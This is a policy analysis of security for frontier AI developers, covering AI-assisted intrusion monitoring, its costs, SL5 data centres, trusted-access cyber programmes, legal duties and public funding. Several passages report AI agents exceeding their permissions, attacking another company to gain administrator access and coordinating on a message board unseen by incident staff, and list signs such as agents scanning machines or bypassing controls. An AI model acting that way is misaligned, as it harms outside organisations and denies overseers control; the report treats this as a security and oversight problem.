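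Token counts can rise when a system works badly. An agent may reread its earlier material at each step, so one that loads a 50,000-token log and then takes 40 steps can process 2 million tokens. A better agent might solve the same case in 10 steps and process a quarter as many. The count comes from the supplier, which charges for the use of its models. The words "up to" also suggest a peak month rather than a typical one.

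ENISA and CERT-EU have used advanced models since July to monitor EU institutions continuously, according to Clubic, which gives no figures for the results. In November the European Commission confirmed a "cyber campaign" against its systems. The monitoring may be how the Commission learned of the campaign, so the attack alone does not show that the monitoring failed. To judge how well the monitoring worked, an outsider would need to know when the attackers entered, what raised the first alert and when someone acted on that alert.

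Hugging Face published enough detail about its July intrusion for outsiders to see that its AI triage helped but came too late to stop the intruding agents from gaining administrator access.

### What would show an effect

To judge whether AI has improved its defences, an organisation needs to know how it performed before introducing it. Even then, a short period without intrusions is weak evidence that the AI helped. Suppose a company suffers one serious intrusion every two years on average and notices every one. Even if its new monitor did nothing, it would have a 61 per cent chance of a year without any. It would need about six years without an intrusion before the probability of this happening by chance fell to 5 per cent. Twelve similar organisations could gather the same evidence in six months by pooling their records, but only if they could detect intrusions and reported them honestly.

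**Comparison groups** deal with another weakness of before-and-after figures, that attackers and software change between the two measurements. A government could introduce a monitor in a randomly chosen half of its departments, and in the rest six months later. During those months, both halves would face much the same attackers. If the departments with the monitor contained intrusions faster, the monitor would be a plausible cause.

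Hardening allows an easier comparison. A developer can give the same code to an AI system and to a human team that work separately. Suppose the AI finds 40 genuine flaws, the people find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The AI has then found 12 of the 30 flaws the people found, or 40 per cent. If it finds other flaws at the same rate, its 40 are about 40 per cent of a total of roughly 100. The estimated total is too low if both sides find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones, but it still indicates roughly how many flaws remain, which the programme totals in the table cannot.

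Unannounced red-team exercises provide attacks whose start time is known. A red team is a group that an organisation hires to attack it. If only a few managers know the date, the security team has to detect the intrusion during ordinary work, among the usual many false alarms. In November the NCSC launched a scheme, announced by Whitehouse, to help critical organisations test their defences with simulated attacks. NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in 2026 also included AI agents, but its new AI stream was designed for training and participants knew they were in an exercise.

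A single exercise is weak evidence that AI improves detection. If a team detected 9 of 10 staged intrusions with AI and 6 of 10 without it, a gap at least that large in the AI's favour would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time even if AI made no difference. The red team should also include patient attackers and insiders with valid accounts, because AI investigators had trouble with them in controlled tests.

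**Published detection times** should separate three intervals: from the first hostile action to the first alert, from the alert to a person accepting it, and from acceptance to containment. AI might cut the first from days to minutes while the second still takes a whole weekend. An outside team should measure these times where possible, because a developer that replays an old incident through its new monitor, as OpenAI did after July, already knows what the monitor has to find.

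The average time taken to find an intruder can also mislead, because a better monitor can raise it. Suppose an organisation has found ten intrusions after ten days each, and a new monitor then uncovers an intruder who has been inside for five years. The average rises from ten days to about 175, although the organisation is safer than before. Reporting the median, which stays at ten days, along with every unusually long case would avoid penalising the discovery. The same report should give the number of false alarms.

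## What stands in the way of adoption

A monitor that works in tests still needs a budget, staff and somebody with the authority to act on its warnings. Frontier developers rarely publish what they spend on security or how many people work on it, so most adoption figures describe companies in general. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* cites a survey in which the share of companies using AI-powered security management rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. It doesn't give the survey's sample or sponsor, and a company that had bought only an email filter might count as an adopter.

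There is one informed guess about frontier developers' progress, from May 2025. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. She based this on her own dealings with the companies.

### Paying a model to read the logs

If a developer's systems write one terabyte of logs a day, that is about 250 billion tokens at four bytes per token. At $2 per million tokens, having a model read everything once would cost $500,000 a day, or about $183 million a year. One terabyte is a modest amount, since the 1,000 Windows computers in ProHunter's dataset produced about 1.2 billion events a day, or 600 gigabytes at an assumed 500 bytes each.

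Ordinary rules can filter out 99.9 per cent of the records before the model reads them, which cuts the cost to $500 a day. But the model never reads the discarded records, and a filter that keeps only failed logins and unfamiliar programs would discard most records of what an insider does with a valid account. Spending another $500 a day on a random sample of the discarded records would hardly help, because the model would read only about one in a thousand of them.

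Storing the discarded records makes more sense, because an investigator could then search them once something else raises an alert. A year of logs would be 365 terabytes. Keeping them would cost about $88,000 a year, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

Having a model investigate alerts is also far cheaper than having it read everything. An investigation that uses 2 million tokens costs $4. At 1,000 alerts a day, as in the earlier example, that is about $1.5 million a year. The 21 analysts needed for the same queue would cost about $3.2 million at an assumed $150,000 each, and the company would need more than 21 to cover weekends. Systems in which several agents challenge each other cost several times more per alert, so they may cost more than the analysts.

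An ordinary company would struggle to pay even the smaller bill. Security budgets grew by an average of 4 per cent in 2025, half the previous year's rate, according to a survey of more than 500 security chiefs by the research company IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. A frontier developer can run its own model at cost, but it can't use the processors analysing logs for research or paying customers at the same time.

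Even a well-funded developer cannot analyse records that its equipment does not produce. Most traffic in a training cluster moves between processors inside the building, whereas security teams usually inspect traffic at the boundary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reports that the networks linking AI processors lack points where a defender could inspect traffic. It also warns that the monitoring methods ordinary companies use may be infeasible at a cluster's data rates. A developer can monitor logins, management systems and the storage that holds saved copies of a model, but it may have little view of the training traffic.

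### Building for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft gives no price, so any estimate has to start from the cost of ordinary data centres. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at almost $40 billion. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb estimates that the shell costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, or $8 billion to $14 billion for a gigawatt. If shielding, guarded entrances and other SL5 features raised the cost of the shell by half, they would add $4 billion to $7 billion. The 50% increase is an assumption, and the estimate excludes the cost of better-protected chips.

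Delays caused by SL5 could cost a developer as much as the construction it requires. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. A developer might therefore object more to the delay than to the building costs.

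The schedule is already tight. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* puts the time between requesting an ordinary data centre and starting construction at 12 to 36 months. A developer that requested one at the end of 2026 would start building between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, while the SL5 Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Local opposition could add to the wait. Straight Arrow News' *Federal data center rules expire in September* reports that, by the tracking group Data Center Watch's count, communities delayed or stopped more than 75 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

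IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, finds that building security into data centers from the start is simpler and cheaper than converting existing buildings. Security features in chips, however, must be part of the original design. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers have little leverage to demand these features because few companies make the chips.

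Models that have finished training could be protected sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build SL5 sites that only run models. These sites would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. Their software would have to stay fixed, with limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response. They would not protect a developer's training runs, where the software changes constantly.

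### Isolation and research speed

Most security measures slow somebody down. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that limits on AI agents "will inevitably involve trade-offs in capability and speed". The SL5 draft, which is stricter than most, forbids interactive coding inside the enclaves that hold the weights, so researchers would have to get every change tested and signed before running it there. If that took two hours per change, a researcher who normally tried ten small changes a day, one after another, could try only four.

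Thiergart and colleagues reduce this problem by letting researchers and models run less thoroughly reviewed code in confined environments outside the enclaves. That helps with experiments that don't use the protected weights, but not with training, fine-tuning or studying the model's internals, which all use them.

Thiergart argued in her talk that US-style compartmentalisation would have "prohibitive productivity costs", that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that few engineers would move to remote sites. Many of the industry's technical staff are also not US citizens, so a citizens-only rule would remove people whom companies cannot replace.

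*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes the opposing view that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast is incompatible with the security such systems need. Both sides can cite the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents had so much freedom that they attacked another company. OpenAI then paused some training to improve its security, so weak isolation can also slow research, although the delay comes later and all at once.

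### Who owns the problem

When a company's own agent breaks into a server, the safety team may see it as model misbehaviour and the security team as an intrusion. Each team has part of the evidence and may expect the other to respond. OpenAI's missed escalations before the Hugging Face attack partly fit this pattern, since some staff knew about the agents' message board but those in charge of incidents did not.

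IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) advises companies to define in advance when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident. Scanning other machines, using unassigned credentials or trying to bypass a control would each trigger a preset action, such as isolating the agent. The definition matters more than which team owns it, because staff then don't have to debate at night whether something is an incident. For now, each company will have to write its own definition. The Foundation for American Innovation found no common vocabulary in existing standards for events such as stealing weights or sabotaging a training run.

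Staff also have to be available. The evidence on this comes from general surveys, often by organisations with something to sell. A 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by Vectra AI, which sells detection software, found that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them. ISC2, which sells professional certification, surveyed about 16,000 security workers in 2025. A third said their organisations did not have the resources to staff their security teams adequately, and AI was the skill most often lacking.

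RAND calls for a security team of about 100 people at SL4. Frontier developers pay well and may find it easier to hire than other employers do, but people who understand both intrusions and model training are probably rare. A company that uses AI for triage needs fewer analysts but more specialists who can check the system's work.

### The price of stopping a run

Suppose a one-gigawatt cluster costs $40 billion and loses its value over five years. Each idle day then wastes about $22 million, not counting any loss from falling behind competitors. Training runs can restart from saved copies called checkpoints, so a pause usually wastes time rather than completed work. The on-call analyst still has to decide whether a suspicious connection justifies a pause that costs almost $1 million an hour.

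If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, pausing the training run for an hour at each alert would pay for itself even if only one alert in 1,000 was real. But the two-stage detector in the earlier example passed on about 24 alerts a day, so an hour's pause for each would keep the run stopped permanently.

A company needs less disruptive responses to try before stopping a run, such as freezing one account or cutting one connection. Egress caps can slow a theft enough to leave time to investigate first. But an agent that is attacking another company does harm at once, so the same delay would be hard to justify. A sensible policy would set out in writing when to investigate first and when to stop the run immediately, and would let the on-call analyst halt a run without asking the manager whose results depend on it.

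### Monitoring employees

Insider detection works by recording what employees do. The SL5 draft has five sensitivity levels. A company would audit accounts and periodically check criminal records at the lowest level, and intensively monitor work on restricted systems at the highest. Staff at the upper levels would also report foreign contacts and travel, accept limits on second jobs and follow restrictions after leaving. Companies would rescreen everyone, from every 18 months at the lowest level to every 13 months at the highest.

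These duties could drive away some of the researchers they are meant to protect, and they may be unlawful in some jurisdictions. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question because of those states' privacy laws. The Illinois law covers biometric data such as fingerprints, which many secure buildings use to control entry. The draft also leaves the screening of staff in foreign offices unresolved.

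AI monitoring makes the privacy problem worse because a model can read every message rather than a sample. But it could also reduce the problem if people saw an employee's messages only after the model had flagged them. Staff privacy would then depend on the model's false positive rate, since each false alarm exposes an innocent person's messages to an investigator.

### Extra obstacles for governments

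Governments often have older computers and fewer specialists. An old system may not produce the telemetry that an AI monitor needs. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in January 2025 that departments were using at least 228 outdated IT systems and that the government did not know how vulnerable they were. Independent assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical systems. One in three government cyber security posts was vacant or held by temporary staff.

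**Procurement** is slow for good reason, since departments must test a tool before they let it read sensitive records. Nevo argues that the delay helps attackers, who can use a new tool as soon as it appears. By AISI's figures, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a department that took 18 months to approve a model could face attackers whose models handle tasks about 14 times as long. Departments could reduce the delay by approving a service with regular model updates instead of a single model, but they would then have to retest each update.

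According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), President Trump signed a memo in June 2026 to speed up the use of AI by the US military and intelligence agencies, in which he also told agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them. Agencies need the same specialists for both jobs, so those working on faster adoption are not available to work on protection.

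**Classified networks** have no connection to a commercial model's servers, so the model has to run inside them. This suits the sites that RAND describes, but the supplier must trust more locations with the weights. It also conflicts with the supplier's wish to watch for misuse, since an intelligence agency is unlikely to let a company read its investigations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them.

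**Dependence on suppliers** can leave defenders exposed to political disputes. In March 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. An agency that had built its defences around one company's model could lose access to it in such a dispute, so it should at least test a second model in advance.

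NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November 2026 exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*), but most of the alliance's members could not replace such a supplier with one of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* projects that single training runs for large frontier models will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It adds that a determined state can always build last year's model, because the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. A year-old model may be good enough to sort alerts, but it may be less useful for finding flaws before an attacker with a newer model does.

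### Trusted access

AI companies limit what their public models will do in cyber security, because the steps for finding a flaw are much the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Trusted-access programmes loosen those limits for people who prove who they are. OpenAI started one in February 2026. Individuals went through automated identity checks, and teams applied through company representatives. The programme's higher tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. On 5 November the company announced a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, for finding and patching flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

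Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a three-tier scheme. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the conditions and the results of Anthropic's own test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each.

| Access | What it permits | Approval | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
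| Public | Little cyber work | None needed | 0 of 50 |
| Defence | Incident response, malware analysis, study of flaws | A few days | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Approved penetration testing, for organisations only | A few weeks | 34 of 50 |
| Specialised | Testing of critical systems such as power grids, with the fewest blocks | Review with the US government | 67.6 per cent |

The Red Team tier does about as well as the model with no safeguards. Above the Defence tier, safety therefore depends mostly on vetting customers and spotting misuse, and a stolen key would bypass the vetting. The test also used only offensive tasks, so it does not measure how often the Defence tier blocks an investigator's legitimate requests, which most defenders would want to know.

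**The case for restriction** is that defenders need a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied the large US technology companies that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Relative to Chinese and Russian companies without access, they more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the extra disclosures. Outside researchers reported about half as many flaws in these companies' code and more in other companies' code, so some of the benefit may have spread.

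The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The share fell because more flaws were disclosed, so this is better evidence that the programme did no harm than that it prevented attacks. Mosk also compares access with no access, but to show that restriction itself helped, a study would have to compare limited release with release to everyone.

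Anthropic's figures are larger but weaker evidence. Its partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. That count comes from the company's own survey of some partners, with 33 reports in total, and the partners classified their findings in different ways.

One argument against restricting access is that it leaves out smaller organisations. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI's Sasha Baker argues that access should not go only to "the Fortune 50". In April 2026, OpenAI opened its programme to vetted agencies at every level of government, while Anthropic favoured a small group. OpenAI gains customers from wide access, but small hospitals and water companies do use the same vulnerable software as large ones.

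Mosk also finds that limited release creates a gap in software security between countries. Anthropic's top tier involves a US government review, so a foreign electricity company may need US approval to test its own grid with the best tools.

Restrictions can also block defenders when their need is most urgent. Hugging Face ran into refusals during its July investigation, and a company that applies for access during an attack could wait days. Organisations should therefore apply before they need it. Access also reduces their privacy. As LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes, they accept closer monitoring of their work in exchange for fewer filters.

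Critics also doubt that restrictions keep much from attackers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reports the argument that open models could already do similar work to Mythos. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, which suggests that restriction can delay attackers, but only by a few months. The delay is useful only if defenders find the worst flaws, fix them and install the patches in that time.

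**Self-hosted open-weight models** give defenders the fallback that Hugging Face used, and no supplier can withdraw it. The organisation has to provide the processors and engineers, accept a model less capable than the newest ones, and trust the model's maker. Since nobody can reliably rule out a backdoor, a ministry that uses a rival state's model should run it without a network connection or permission to change the ministry's systems. These restrictions make the model better suited to reading old logs than to live response.

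### Why companies spend too little

A developer pays for security but shares the benefits with others. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a theft from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the measure saves it an average of $30 million a year, so the developer would lose money by adopting it. If the total harm to all parties is $5 billion, the measure prevents an average of $150 million in harm a year, three times what it costs.

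Managers also cannot see the benefit. In this example, a manager who cancelled the measure would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through the year without a theft, and might conclude that the money had been wasted. Nevo adds that a company which spends heavily while its competitors do not is at a disadvantage. In the 2025 safety frameworks that Nevo cites, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for comparably dangerous models.

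Competition can also encourage better security. A ministry or bank may choose the supplier it considers safer, and a public breach drives customers away. But buyers can only reward security that they can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' claims, so that companies no longer assess themselves. Auditors chosen and paid by the developer may be lenient, so the proposal depends on who appoints them. Auditors also need a standard to audit against. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that the US standards body NIST published its first draft guidance on AI data centres only in August 2026.

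### Legal duties

The most direct legal duty comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

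The accompanying code of practice explains how a company can comply. Companies that sign it set a security goal covering at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which is roughly the range of SL3. The code's measures include intrusion detection and background checks for people who might gain access to unreleased weights. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

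California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law counts theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have this duty if a spy copied a model without causing such harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

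None of these laws requires companies to meet SL4 or SL5, or to use AI for monitoring. That may be wise, since a law that named a technique could soon be out of date. A reporting deadline still gives a company a reason to investigate quickly, but only once it knows about the breach, so a developer with poor detection may have less to report than a careful one.

Voluntary arrangements are more demanding but have no penalties. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders. In 2026 the US government started a voluntary programme to test models, in which the National Security Agency has a major role. The agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), so the public cannot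 tell which companies have not joined.

Sharing intelligence would cost less than most other measures. According to IAPS, OpenAI judged that the attacker behind a significant breach in 2023 had no link to a foreign government, so it did not tell the authorities. An intelligence agency with other evidence might have reached a different conclusion. The US government plans a centre for sharing information about AI security, but IAPS notes that it would cover critical industries that use AI, not the companies that develop frontier models.

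### Public money

Nevo proposes that the US government pay for some of the protection that companies will not buy. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security operations. The National Security Agency would help audit AI companies' software, and DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure code automatically. Government hackers would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with undisclosed flaws and physical break-ins, beyond what commercial testers can do.

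The most expensive part is a set of government-owned SL5 data centres, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. Small pilot sites that only run finished models would come first, so the government could learn what works before paying for full-scale construction.

The specialists in Gekker and colleagues' paper also support public investment in security that companies cannot justify commercially. IAPS suggests starting with research, including two new DARPA managers for AI hardware and supply chains, which would cost a tiny fraction of what Nevo's programme would. Thiergart prefers incentives, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level. These need less public spending, but they might raise other customers' electricity bills or leave neighbours worse off.

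This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the proposals come from a small group of people. Nevo worked on RAND's studies of weights and of insights. Brass-Gershovich was lead author on the insights study and also co-wrote IAPS's report on data centres.

Companies that can afford protection may still lack a reason to buy it if the benefits go mostly to others. IAPS notes that data centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so even a programme costing tens of billions would be small by comparison. The government could require companies to buy the protection instead of subsidising it, though foreign competitors might not face the same rule. Public funding is easier to defend for red teams and shared research than for buildings that mainly serve one company.

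Nevo argues that the programme need not slow AI progress, because it would only develop the tools and leave the decision to use them for later. This makes the programme easier for companies to accept, but it postpones the conflict between security and speed. Even if developers could switch on SL5 within the task force's six months, a developer in a close race would have to decide whether to do so while its competitors kept working at full speed.
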